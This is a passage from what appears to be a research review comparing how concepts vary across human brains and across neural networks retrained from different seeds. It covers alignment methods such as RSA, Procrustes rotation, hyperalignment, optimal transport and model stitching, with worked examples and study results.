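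Each person's pattern for concreteness in one story was more similar to their own pattern in another story than to other people's. Matching these patterns identified the right person from the 45 in 16.5% of attempts, compared with 2.2% by chance. Patterns for word frequency, emotional tone and emotional intensity were less accurate, at 4.4% to 8.8%.

Loudness identified people best, at 22.1%. This doesn't fit well with the idea that low-level properties are the most alike across people, since loudness is about as low-level as a property of speech can be. But it isn't good evidence that people have highly personal concepts of loudness. Botch and Finn compared patterns voxel by voxel, so their method probably identifies people partly by where their functions are located in the brain. The success with concreteness could have the same cause.

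Botch and Finn next estimated separate patterns for the most concrete 30% and the most abstract 30% of nouns. The concrete pattern identified the listener 14% of the time, and the abstract pattern 6.4%. In 72 regions, the concrete pattern was also more consistent within a person, relative to its similarity between people, than the abstract pattern was, and no region showed the reverse. They conclude that representations of abstractness are unstable even within one person, and that this instability explains the variation between people better than individual differences in meaning do.

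That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. The stories contained different nouns, so a person's pattern for abstract nouns might change between stories because "idea" and "plan" have less in common than "bread" and "cheese". Botch and Finn partly addressed this by sorting the nouns into clusters with similar meanings. Patterns for *different* concrete clusters matched across stories better than patterns for the *same* abstract cluster. This makes differences in word meaning a less likely explanation, but the comparison is still between groups of words. A direct test would present the same abstract words repeatedly in different contexts, and Botch and Finn recommend choosing stories that would allow it.

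In a 2026 conference abstract, *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues report the opposite of Wang and Bi's result. Across three experiments with 44, 44 and 23 participants, people rated their familiarity with a total of 806 nouns while in the scanner. For each noun, the researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which measures how closely all the participants' activity patterns agreed. Agreement was higher for abstract nouns. In the default mode network, the correlation between a noun's concreteness and agreement about it was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the three experiments, so concreteness accounted for about 42%, 21% and 14% of the variation in agreement.

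The correlation was also negative across the whole cortex and in regions where individuals responded consistently. It remained after controls for word frequency, word length, the age at which people learn the word and the variety of contexts in which it appears. Mazurchuk and colleagues argue that abstract concepts rest on social and emotional experience, just as concrete ones rest on seeing, hearing and handling things. A brain map based on that contrast correlated at 0.91 with one based on concreteness ratings. If they are right, abstract words have their own shared basis in experience, and there is no reason to expect people to differ more about them than about concrete words.

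### Explaining the conflict

Sample size favours Mazurchuk and colleagues, who had more participants and many more words, and who found the same result three times. Chance in which words were chosen is unlikely to explain the conflict alone. With 90 randomly chosen words, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.1, so a true correlation of −0.38 would very rarely appear positive. Chance in which people were chosen could matter more, since there were only 20, as could a difference in the kinds of words.

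Wang and Bi used Chinese nouns that ranged from physical objects to social, emotional and logical concepts such as "effect", according to *Concept list Wang 2021 90* in Concepticon, a database of word lists. Social and emotional nouns might activate the same regions in everyone, while logical nouns might not. If most of the abstract nouns in the larger experiments were social or emotional, both sets of results could be correct for the words used. Researchers could check this by analysing each type of abstract noun separately.

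*Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello, Dupré la Tour and Gallant, 2025) modelled how hundreds of concepts were represented in the brains of 24 people who listened to stories, and found the largest individual differences in regions that represent social information. This makes it doubtful that people agree about social concepts such as honesty and harm, although the explanation above might seem to predict that they do. Perhaps social words activate the same regions in everyone, but the details of that activity differ from person to person.

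Botch and Finn may disagree with Mazurchuk and colleagues because they used different tasks. A story gives an abstract noun a specific meaning, so "plan" may refer to a burglary in one story and a wedding in the next. A familiarity test presents the noun without context, so people may default to a common meaning. But Wang and Bi also presented single words, so context can't explain why their result differs from that of Mazurchuk and colleagues. The familiarity test could also have raised agreement if abstract nouns took more effort to judge and that effort produced a similar pattern in everyone. The controls for word frequency and age of learning make this less likely but don't rule it out.

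The studies also use different measures. Wang and Bi's ratings capture how a person relates words to one another, which is closer to representational geometry and doesn't depend on location in the brain. The intraclass correlation compares whole patterns of activation, so it could be high for "justice" because every abstract noun activates the same social and emotional regions, even if nothing in the pattern is specific to justice. An abstract word could therefore activate the same regions in two people who relate it to other words differently. This would reconcile the larger experiments with Wang and Bi's ratings, but less easily with their brain data.

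A stricter test is whether one person's brain pattern for "justice" matches another person's pattern for "justice" better than it matches that person's pattern for a different abstract word. Vargas and Just (2022), in *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts*, did something like this with 28 abstract concepts in English and Mandarin speakers. Using dimensions common to both groups, such as social content, they identified concepts from brain activity in the other language with a rank accuracy of 0.65, where chance is 0.5. People therefore share some of what is specific to each abstract concept, even across languages. But without a matched set of concrete concepts, we can't tell from this result whether people share less for abstract concepts than for concrete ones.

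Noise lowers the measured agreement between people. If people respond less consistently to abstract words, it may have exaggerated Wang and Bi's result. It could have created Mazurchuk and colleagues' conflicting result only if responses to concrete nouns were less consistent than responses to abstract ones. Restricting the analysis to consistent regions doesn't rule this out, because a region can be consistent overall but noisy for particular words. Scanning each person twice on the same nouns would allow a separate correction for each word.

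### Disagreement about concrete words

People also disagree about what concrete words mean. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Half of the participants compared animals and half compared American politicians. Each question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time. The researchers then grouped people by their answers, using a statistical model that allowed for this inconsistency and favoured fewer groups. They estimate that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population. People were mostly unaware of these differences, and typically guessed that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when very few did.

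Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between people averaged 50% and was as low as 33% for some concepts. These figures are hard to interpret because those below 50% can't be simple pairwise agreement. If a share *p* of people choose one of two answers, a random pair agrees with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. The estimate of the number of variants doesn't depend on these agreement figures, and an experiment in which 1,000 people judged features, such as whether a finch is smart, gave similar numbers.

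Some of the variation may come from how people compare things in general. Lupyan, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and coauthors found that people who give more weight to biological categories when comparing animals also give more weight to categories when comparing artefacts. Two people may therefore know the same facts about penguins even if one groups them with dolphins and the other with chickens.

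The model's results included more variants for politicians than for animals. Political attitudes are a more likely cause than abstractness, since Joe Biden is no more abstract than a penguin. People's ideas of honesty and harm may vary for similar reasons. Two training runs on the same text are exposed to the same political views, so this source of variation would be largely absent between them.

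The concrete–abstract scale in these experiments also differs from the distinction that matters for safety, which is between concepts and low-level features such as punctuation or spelling. Under that distinction, "penguin" and "deception" are both abstract. Even if Wang and Bi are right about "relationship" and "table", they compared two concepts that are abstract in this sense. The brain evidence therefore supports greater variation in the position of high-level functions, but it doesn't settle whether abstract meanings vary more, and it shows almost nothing about how the variation in either kind of concept compares with that in low-level features.

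## How neuroscientists align brains that are organised differently

*Heritability of movie-evoked brain activity and connectivity* explains that brains can process a stimulus similarly but in different locations, which can hide the similarity. Functional alignment methods match brains by their responses, aiming to remove these differences in location. Many methods for comparing neural networks use the same mathematics.

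### A small example

Suppose systems A and B have two units each, which could be neurons, voxels or entries in an activation. Both receive three short texts.

| Text | Response of A | Response of B |
|---|---|---|
| A recipe | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| A weather forecast | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| A lie | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

The cosine between A's response and B's response is 0 for every text, so a unit-by-unit comparison finds no similarity between the systems. But in both systems, the responses to the recipe and the forecast are √2 apart, and the response to the lie is at a distance of 1 from each. Rotating A's responses anticlockwise by 90 degrees, which sends (*x*, *y*) to (−*y*, *x*), reproduces B's responses exactly.

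### Comparing tables of distances

RSA uses those distances without finding the rotation. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes three steps. A researcher estimates the pattern of activity that each stimulus evokes, calculates how dissimilar every pair of patterns is, and correlates the resulting table with the table from another brain or model. The table contains only three distances for three texts, but 4,950 for 100 texts. A popular measure of dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which is unaffected by the overall level of activity. If the two sets of dissimilarities may not be linearly related, the researcher correlates their ranks instead.

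Representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires both systems to receive the same stimuli, but the researcher doesn't need to know which voxels correspond across brains, or to collect extra data to find out. However, RSA provides no map for moving a probe from one model to the other.

A high score can also be misleading. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that when the stimuli contain confounds, two systems can score highly even if they classify objects in qualitatively different ways. For example, if every deceptive text in a test set is long and every honest one is short, a model that represents only deception and a model that represents only length would produce the same table. Choosing texts in which deception and length vary independently avoids this problem.

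### Finding the rotation

To translate between systems, a researcher needs the rotation itself. Let *A* and *B* be matrices with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to

minimise ‖*AR* − *B*‖² over all *R* with *R*ᵀ*R* = *I*

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. *R* can be a rotation or a reflection, so it preserves every distance and angle among A's responses. Andreella, Finos and Lindquist (2022), in *Enhanced hyperalignment via spatial prior information*, give the standard solution, which uses the singular value decomposition:

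*A*ᵀ*B* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, and then *R* = *UV*ᵀ

This works because the squared error expands to ‖*A*‖² + ‖*B*‖² − 2 tr(*R*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*B*), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on *R*, so the error is smallest when the trace is largest. Substituting the decomposition turns the trace into a weighted sum of the diagonal entries of *V*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*U*, with the singular values as weights. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when the matrix is the identity, which happens when *R* = *UV*ᵀ. In the example, the singular values are 3 and 1, so the error is 4 + 4 − 2 × (3 + 1) = 0.

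Now suppose that B responds to the lie exactly as it does to the forecast, with (−1, 0). The correlation between the two distance tables falls from 1 to 0.5. The best rotation for all three texts changes from 90 degrees to 108, because turning past 90 degrees reduces the total error. This rotation leaves A's response to the lie 0.69 away from B's. It also leaves the responses to the recipe and the forecast each 0.32 away from their counterparts, although B's responses to those two texts haven't changed. Fitting the rotation to the recipe and the forecast alone recovers the 90 degrees and leaves the whole discrepancy, a distance of 1, in the responses to the lie.

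This suggests fitting a map on one kind of material and testing it on another, but that can fail in a real network. Two texts are enough to determine a rotation in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions, ordinary text may hardly vary along the directions that matter for honesty, which would leave the map almost arbitrary there. This may be why Armstrong and colleagues' transferred tools worked so much better once the fitting data included unlabelled text of the relevant kind. It is safer to include such text when fitting the map and to test on different examples.

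The remaining disagreement also depends on which maps the researcher allows. For the altered version of B, the results are:

| Map from A to B | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Rotation fitted to the recipe and the forecast only | 1.00 |
| Best rotation for all three texts | 0.68 |
| Best linear map | 0.33 |
| Best linear map plus a constant | 0 |

The last map fits perfectly even though A distinguishes the lie from the forecast and B doesn't. It can do this because it ignores A's first unit, the only one that separates those two texts. Fitting a map from B to A would expose the problem, since no map can turn B's single response to both texts into two different responses. Testing on new texts would also help, as with any flexible map.

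### Building a common template

James Haxby and colleagues introduced hyperalignment in 2011 to extend this idea to a group. Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperalignment*, set out the problem as finding a rotation *R*ᵢ for each person that minimises

Σᵢ ‖*X*ᵢ*R*ᵢ − *M*‖²

Here *X*ᵢ holds person *i*'s responses over time, and the template *M* is the average of everyone's rotated responses. No direct formula gives the rotations and the template, because each depends on the other.

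*Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* (Van Uden, Nastase and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure and applies it to 18 people who watched an hour of a nature documentary. One person's responses serve as the first reference. The researchers rotate a second person's responses to match it, average the two, rotate a third person's responses to match the average, and continue through the group. In a second pass, they align everyone to the result and average again to get the final template. They then compute a rotation from each person's responses into the template. The transpose of that rotation maps from the template back to the person's responses, so the researchers can convert the group's data into the form of one person's brain responses. A model trained on data converted this way from 17 people predicted the eighteenth person's responses to a new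 part of the film better than a model trained on that person's own data.

An unrestricted rotation could mix signals from opposite ends of the brain. To prevent this, Van Uden and colleagues fitted a separate rotation within each of many overlapping discs of cortex with a 20-millimetre radius, called searchlights. They then added the rotations together. The combined map is not exactly a rotation, so it preserves distances only approximately and locally.

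Andreella and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that the template depends on the order in which people enter the procedure. To fix this, they decompose *X*ᵢᵀ*M* + *kF* instead of *X*ᵢᵀ*M*. The entries of *F* are large for pairs of voxels that are close together, and *k* sets how much weight anatomy gets. This gives a unique answer that favours mixing nearby voxels.

Alignment also requires varied data. Haxby and colleagues report that alignments fitted to brain responses to films generalise to other experiments, such as viewing still pictures, while those fitted to responses to a few controlled stimuli may work only in the original experiment. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a whole-brain version of Andreella and colleagues' method was fitted to 40 activity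 maps per person. It performed worse on new maps than anatomical alignment alone because it could transfer only linear combinations of those 40 maps.

### Aligning connections instead of responses

Hyperalignment normally requires everyone to receive the same stimuli at the same times. *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli* notes that such data are often unavailable. Connectivity hyperalignment avoids this requirement by making each row of the matrix represent a target region elsewhere in the brain instead of a moment in a film. Each entry is the correlation over time between that target and one point on the cortex. The rest of the procedure is the same. The method works even on people resting in the scanner, or on people who watched different films.

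The method assumes that the targets correspond across people, which researchers usually ensure by aligning the brains anatomically. Networks have no anatomy, but models with the same vocabulary have the same output tokens, which could serve as targets. The map *M* = *G*_B⁻¹*G*_A from the identifiability argument uses tokens this way. It comes from each run's weights for the tokens and doesn't require comparing responses to shared text, but it applies only to the final layer.

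### How much alignment recovers

Haxby and colleagues report results for both kinds of hyperalignment on the same film data. In one test, a classifier had to identify a short segment of the film from a person's brain activity, using only other people's responses. The other tests correlated representational geometries and connectivity profiles across people.

| Agreement between people | Anatomical alignment | Response hyperalignment | Connectivity hyperalignment |
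|---|---|---|---|
| Film segments identified | 1.0% | 13.7% | 10.4% |
| Correlation of representational geometry | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Correlation of connectivity profiles | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The researchers tested the maps on data they hadn't used to fit them, so overfitting can't explain these gains. Each method did best on the kind of data it aligned, but also greatly improved agreement on the other kind. The correlation of representational geometry rose, even though rotations don't change distances, because the searchlights move information into and out of each small region. Before alignment, RSA was comparing patches of cortex that contained partly different information. Comparing networks could go wrong in a similar way if two runs did the same processing in different layers.

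*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* provides further evidence that comparing brains location by location can miss what they share. It found many shared dimensions of response, but only about the ten largest had the same spatial layout in everyone. The rest appeared only after rotating each person's responses separately.

Alignment also makes the remaining differences between people more informative. To test this, researchers measure how much each pair of people differs, then check whether independent data give the same pattern. Haxby and colleagues report that hyperalignment made the differences smaller but more reliable in 82% of searchlights. Without alignment, large differences in where information is located obscure smaller but consistent differences in the information itself.

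The differences that remain after alignment also relate to behaviour. In *The neural basis of intelligence in fine-grained cortical topographies*, Feilong, Guntupalli and Haxby (2021) used the brain connections of 876 people to predict their general intelligence, as measured by ten cognitive tests. On average across brain regions, fine-grained connections recorded during tasks accounted for 27.3% of the variance in intelligence after hyperalignment, compared with 17.6% after a method that warps each cortex to match a template. The gain was larger in regions where people's layouts differed more.

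For training runs, the question is therefore whether abstract concepts differ more than low-level features after the runs are aligned, and whether those differences are reliable. A researcher could fit a map between two runs, measure the remaining error for each concept on two separate sets of texts, and check whether the same concepts have large errors on both. If honesty has a large error on one set and a small one on the other, the choice of texts is a more likely cause than a difference between the runs.

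### The choice of template

Templates can work better for some people than for others. *Boosting hyperalignment performance with age-specific templates* (Zhang, Gobbini and colleagues, 2026) built one set of templates from adults aged 18 to 45 and another from adults aged 65 to 90, then tested both sets on people who hadn't contributed to them. Templates from a person's own age group gave better predictions of that person's connections for 98.6% of the younger adults and 94.4% of the older ones. The average improvement was small. The correlation between predicted and measured connections, after a standard transformation, rose from 0.557 to 0.572 in the younger group and from 0.413 to 0.428 in the older group. Predictions of responses to a film improved more for younger adults (0.244 to 0.293) than for older ones (0.161 to 0.166).

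For connections, the advantage was greatest in frontal and parietal regions. When Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between people, the advantage was much smaller in visual cortex. An unsuitable template could therefore make high-level regions look more variable, relative to sensory regions, than they are. The same could happen with models if a template built mostly from Llama models suited Qwen's low-level features but not its abstract concepts. For comparisons between groups, Zhang and colleagues recommend aligning everyone to one template, such as one built from equal numbers of people from each group. Group-specific templates are better for predictions within a group.

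The opposite problem arises when the template contains data from the people being compared. In *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data*, Jeganathan, Paton and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could identify which of 18 tasks a person was doing from their brain activity. Accuracy was higher when the same people had supplied the template, as in most earlier research, but this was partly an artefact. Because the template includes each person's own data, it resembles their data at each point, which biases the map towards leaving points where they are. The map then partly reproduces anatomical alignment, which happens to help when the data are noisy. The bias shrinks as more people contribute to the template.

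With a template from other people, functional alignment alone was slightly less accurate (85.6%) than anatomical alignment alone (87.2%), while an equal mixture reached 93.6%. Jeganathan and colleagues chose the proportions using the same 20 people, but the mixture also beat both alternatives in further groups. These results seem inconsistent with the thirteenfold gain in identifying film segments, but the tests probably explain the difference. Tasks such as moving a hand or viewing faces activate large areas that anatomical alignment matches well, whereas telling apart two moments of a film requires fine detail. A difference between low-level features and abstract concepts could also come from the tests, so researchers should compare them using tests of similar difficulty.

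### Keeping only what people share

The shared response model, which Po-Hsuan Chen and colleagues proposed in 2015, keeps a fixed number *k* of dimensions and discards the rest:

*X*ᵢ ≈ *SW*ᵢᵀ, with *W*ᵢᵀ*W*ᵢ = *I*

*S* contains *k* time courses common to everyone, and *W*ᵢ describes how person *i*'s voxels express them. One way to fit the model is to guess *S*, find each *W*ᵢ by a Procrustes step, replace *S* with the average of *X*ᵢ*W*ᵢ, and repeat. Like ordinary hyperalignment, this requires a shared stimulus. Andreella and colleagues say it classifies more accurately than hyperalignment and is easier to run on large datasets, but it gives no unique solution and loses the spatial layout of the data. Haxby and colleagues say that discarding dimensions distorts the representational geometry, though it also seems to remove noise.

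A small *k* is a particular problem for safety concepts. The model minimises squared error over all the data, so it tends to keep dimensions that vary a lot. A concept that appears in few texts contributes little to that error and may fall outside the *k* dimensions, even if every system represents it in the same way. Ordinary Procrustes has a milder form of this bias, because common, high-variance features have the most influence on the rotation. A map fitted to everyday text could thus align punctuation better than deception merely because punctuation is more frequent, which would look like evidence that abstract concepts vary more between runs.

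### Optimal transport

Optimal transport treats alignment as moving material from one brain to another at the lowest cost. Let *C*ᵢⱼ be the difference between the responses of point *i* in one brain and point *j* in the other, and let *R*ᵢⱼ be how much of point *i* goes to point *j*. The method finds non-negative amounts that

minimise Σᵢⱼ *R*ᵢⱼ*C*ᵢⱼ − *ε* × entropy(*R*)

while giving every point the same total weight. The entropy term spreads each point over several destinations, and a larger *ε* spreads it more widely. Barbarant and colleagues add anatomy by making the cost a weighted average of the difference in responses and a measure of distance on the cortex. They fit the whole brain at once, which avoids having to choose a searchlight size.

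The spreading also smooths the data, which raises correlations between people whether or not the alignment is better. When Barbarant and colleagues gave the method only anatomical information, correlations still rose above those from ordinary anatomical alignment, an increase they attribute to smoothing. They therefore also tested whether a classifier trained on one person's data worked on another's, a measure that smoothing affects less.

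Optimal transport has a more basic limitation for networks, because it matches units and can't rotate them. In the original example, B's second unit responds exactly as A's first does, so transport can match them. But B's first unit gives the opposite responses to A's second, and transport's non-negative weights can't reverse a sign. An arbitrary rotation would remove even the first match. McCann found that seeds differ by a random-looking rotation, which suggests that matching single units will miss most of what two runs share. Transport may be more useful for matching whole layers. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a version that matches layers across models and regions across brains, and tests the brain version on four people who viewed the same 1,000 images.

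### Functional localisers

A functional localiser finds the region with a given function separately in each person, so researchers don't have to map one brain to another. To find a face-selective region, for example, a researcher shows each person faces and objects, subtracts the average response to objects from the average response to faces at every voxel, and keeps the voxels with the largest differences. The region can be in a different place in each person. This method takes extra scanning time for every function and every person, but it doesn't require everyone to see the same stimuli at the same moments.

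The result of a localiser depends on the contrast it uses. Most objects are inanimate, so contrasting faces with objects also contrasts animate things with inanimate ones. When Haxby and colleagues compared a direction that separates faces from objects with one that separates primates from insects, activity along the two directions during a film correlated at 0.83. A localiser based on faces and objects therefore can't establish which property a region represents.

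A contrast can also look more important than it is. In the same part of visual cortex, the primate–insect direction accounted for over half of the variance in responses to still images of animals and objects, but only 6% in responses to a film. Similarly, a direction that dominates a model's activations on a set of honest and deceptive statements may matter little when the model reads ordinary text.

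Hyperalignment can sometimes replace a localiser. Haxby and colleagues describe predicting where a person's face-selective areas are from other people's localisers and everyone's brain responses to the same film. In several visual areas, these predictions correlated at over 0.80 with the person's own localiser results.

### Counterparts for neural networks

Most of these methods have a direct equivalent for networks.

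| Method for brains | Equivalent for networks | A common way to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Comparing tables of distances between activations | The texts confound two properties |
| Hyperalignment | A rotation or linear map between activations | The map is too flexible, or the fitting texts lack the concept |
| Shared response model | A small set of dimensions common to several models | Rare concepts fall outside the shared dimensions |
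| Optimal transport | Matching units or layers | Rotated features have no matching unit |
| Functional localiser | A concept vector, built from contrasting examples | The contrast includes another property |

A concept vector is calculated by the same subtraction as a localiser, but the result is a direction in activation space instead of a set of locations. Researchers can build one separately in each model without a map between models, but the vectors may not represent the same thing.

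Relative representations remove the need for a fitted map in another way. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a set of reference inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each:

*r*(*x*) = (cos(*x*, *a*₁), cos(*x*, *a*₂), …, cos(*x*, *a*ₙ))

With the recipe and the forecast as anchors, the lie becomes (0.71, 0.71) in both A and the original B. In the altered B it becomes (0, 1), so the difference is visible without any alignment.

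Moschella and colleagues applied this to FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained on different text, using 300 anchors to compare about 20,000 words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones. This may overstate the agreement, because lists of similarities can be similar even for unrelated words. Still, a word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself. The two sets agreed less on finer structure, with an average overlap of 0.34 to 0.39 between a word's neighbours in each.

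The method assumes that runs differ only by rotation, reflection and scale. But two runs can make identical next-token predictions even if one stretches some directions more than others. The cosines will then differ, although a linear map would match the runs perfectly. The relative representation may also contain little information about honesty if the anchors don't vary in honesty.

### Model stitching and false agreement

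Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. A researcher runs an input through the early layers of model A, applies a small trainable map *T*, and feeds the result into the later layers of model B. Training adjusts only *T*, so that the combined output is correct or matches the output of one of the models. If the combination performs as well as B alone, many researchers conclude that A and B represent similar information at that point. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives this some theoretical support by showing that similarity between the models' tables of pairwise similarities can bound the error after stitching.

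Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that the conclusion can be badly wrong. They trained one image model on plain patches of colour and another on grey handwritten digits, then stitched the colour model into the digit model. Given only colour patches, the stitched model matched each colour to its assigned digit with 100% accuracy, compared with 99.0% for the digit model on actual digits. They also replaced the first model with random numbers, grouped into one cluster per class, and stitched these into the later layers of a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This gave 100% accuracy, while the ImageNet model classified real photographs correctly 76.13% of the time.

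These results are less strange if each class already forms a separate cluster. The stitch can then learn to send each cluster to wherever the later layers produce the right label, whatever the cluster originally represented. Consistent with this, accuracy fell when Smith and colleagues added noise that made the clusters overlap. Stitching does have limits, since the same random numbers achieved less than 5% accuracy when stitched into the ImageNet model's earliest layers.

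The experiments show that successful stitching isn't enough to establish that two models share a concept. For example, two models could both separate the honest and deceptive texts in a dataset, one by tracking intent and the other by tracking tone, and a stitch trained on the labels would connect them easily. But the experiments use unusual cases, in which the sender's representation reveals the label directly, so they don't show that most models that stitch well represent different things.

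A researcher can reduce this risk with a stricter training objective, in which the map learns to reproduce B's own activations on the same texts, without labels, rather than to produce the right output. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that this can be too strict, because it penalises differences that B's later layers ignore, whereas matching only the output is too loose. As a compromise, it proposes training the stitched model to reproduce B's activations from the stitch up to the second-last layer. Stitching from an untrained network is a useful control, because any success there comes from what the map has learned or from structure already in the input, not from a concept that both models learned in training.

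Measures that don't involve behaviour have the opposite weakness. According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), structural measures such as Procrustes distance and centred kernel alignment often fail functional tests. They can be insensitive to changes that greatly affect a model's predictions and highly sensitive to changes that don't affect them.

### Where the analogy with brains breaks down

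Neuroscientists can use anatomy to check an alignment independently. A map that sends one person's visual cortex to another's frontal lobe is almost certainly wrong, and Jeganathan and colleagues' results suggest that anatomical information improves even maps that aren't obviously wrong. The order of units within a network layer usually has no such meaning, so researchers who align networks have fewer ways to notice a bad map. However, they don't need searchlights and can align a whole layer with a single rotation.

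Artificial networks are much easier to measure than brains. Van Uden and colleagues got about 1,500 noisy scans per person from an hour of film, and each voxel combined the activity of a great many neurons. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit exactly for millions of texts, so it is practical to fit large linear maps and still test them on plenty of new text.

Researchers can also intervene on a network, which is rarely possible in a person. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) uses interventions to avoid two weaknesses of stitching. Stitching tests only one direction at a time, and it can use parts of A's activation that don't affect A's own behaviour. Grant's method learns a rotation for each model that puts the information relevant to a behaviour into a few coordinates. It then copies those coordinates from one model into the other and checks whether the second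 model behaves accordingly.

For example, Grant trained small networks to read a series of symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Suppose model A has read three symbols and model B has read five. If the two models represent number in the same way, copying the relevant coordinates from A to B should make B produce three responses, and copying them from B to A should make A produce five. The altered B in the worked example would fail this kind of test for the lie because it has only one state for both the lie and the forecast, so nothing copied from it to A could indicate which of the two B had read.

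## Networks retrained from different random seeds

The most direct test of the hypothesis is to retrain a network with only the random seed changed. The most detailed experiments of this kind use image classifiers.

### Late layers and abstract categories

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of All-CNN-C, a nine-layer network, to sort small photographs into ten categories. The copies differed only in their starting weights and reached similar accuracy, from 84.4% to 85.9%. They then gave each copy 1,000 new images, 100 from each category, and used RSA to compare the copies at every layer. For each copy, they tabulated the distances between all 499,500 pairs of images. They then squared the correlation between two copies' tables to get the share of variance the tables have in common.

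The tables were very similar in the first layer, but agreement fell with depth, to 44% in the last layer. These percentages are squared correlations, so 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. In a second design, All-CNN-7, agreement fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, it fell to 62% in one late layer but rose again to 84% in the second-to-last. Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on entirely separate photographs of the same categories, which reduced agreement by about as much as changing the starting weights did.

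Late layers of an image classifier respond to whole objects, so this looks like evidence that abstract features vary more between training runs. The next analysis points the other way. Mehrer and colleagues averaged each network's activations over the 100 images in a category to get ten category centres, then compared networks on the 45 distances between those centres. In the last layer of All-CNN-C, the shared variance was:

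| Distance measure | Individual images | Category centres |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation distance | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The networks therefore differed mostly in where they placed individual images within a category. One network might place a white cat on grass near other white cats, and another might place it near other animals on grass, though both put cats close to dogs and far from trucks. When the researchers averaged random groups of images instead, the centres agreed less (95% interval 0.14 to 0.81), so averaging alone doesn't explain the result.

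A late layer can therefore vary between networks without its abstract categories varying, as happened here. A category such as "cat" is abstract in the relevant sense, since two photographs of cats may share no edges or colours. In the same layer of the same networks, the categories matched well but the details of individual images matched badly. Average agreement across a whole layer can't show this difference, because a late layer contains both kinds of information.

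This is encouraging for concept vectors, which are differences between two centres. If the distances between all the centres are the same in two networks, so are the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them. A probe that scores one text at a time depends on where that text falls within its cluster, so its scores could vary more between runs.

But category labels on every training image helped the networks, whereas nobody labels the sentences in a language model's pretraining corpus as honest or deceptive. The labels don't fully explain the results, since training rewarded the networks for separating the ten categories but not for arranging them in any particular way. The comparison also confounds abstraction with coarseness, because a category is a coarser distinction than the position of one image. A better test would compare categories with a coarse low-level property, such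 as whether an image is mostly dark, in the same layer.

Agreement also depends on how the networks are trained. It was highest after the first pass through the training images and fell as accuracy improved (*r* = −0.91), for category centres as well as individual images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised agreement in the last layer from 44% to 64.7% at a rate of 60%, apparently because it grouped the images in each category more tightly around the centre, so individual images could vary less. But at a rate of 80%, agreement about the category centres fell from 0.88 to 0.74.

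Some of the disagreement may come from the measure, correlation distance. The units in these networks never have negative activations, and two networks can solve the task equally well with activations that differ by a rotation within that non-negative space, which changes the correlation distances. Subtracting the average activation first reduces this problem, and it raised agreement slightly.

Late layers do not always vary more than earlier ones. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), small networks trained on synthetic tasks were more alike in layers 4–6 than in layer 3. Networks with different seeds were also more alike when they trained on several tasks at once, as Huh and colleagues' first cause of convergence predicts.

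### Shared dimensions and different behaviour

An overall similarity score can hide a mixture of features that every network learns and features that only one learns. Chen and Bonner (2024) report in *Accounting for the reliability of deep neural networks in representational modeling* that image networks learn some dimensions from every random start and others with no consistency. Dimensions that account for less of the variance in a network's activations tend to be less reliable, though many are still reliable.

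A concept that few inputs express contributes little variance, so it is more likely to be among the unreliable dimensions, whether it is abstract or low-level. Chen and Bonner also recommend including disagreement between seeds in the noise ceiling when comparing networks with brains. That would be a mistake in a study of whether seeds differ, because it would treat those differences as noise.

Networks trained from different seeds also behave differently. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, compared networks on three tasks: sorting objects into 16 categories, recognising digits and judging the tilt of a striped patch. For each task they trained 20 to 60 copies of a network, matching the number of people in a corresponding human experiment. The copies had similar overall accuracy, but some were reliably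 better than others or favoured particular answers. The average image-by-image correlation between copies ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 across measures such as accuracy, confidence and reaction time. That range combines the three tasks, so it doesn't show whether the copies agreed more about tilt, a low-level property, than about objects.

Changing the architecture probably matters more than changing the seed. *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations* (Peng, Chow and Palmeri, 2026) tested how much the representations of objects in 19 image models shifted when the images were altered. Architecture accounted for 96.5% of the variance. Agreement between seeds therefore probably overstates agreement between model families.

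### Ten seeds at five sizes

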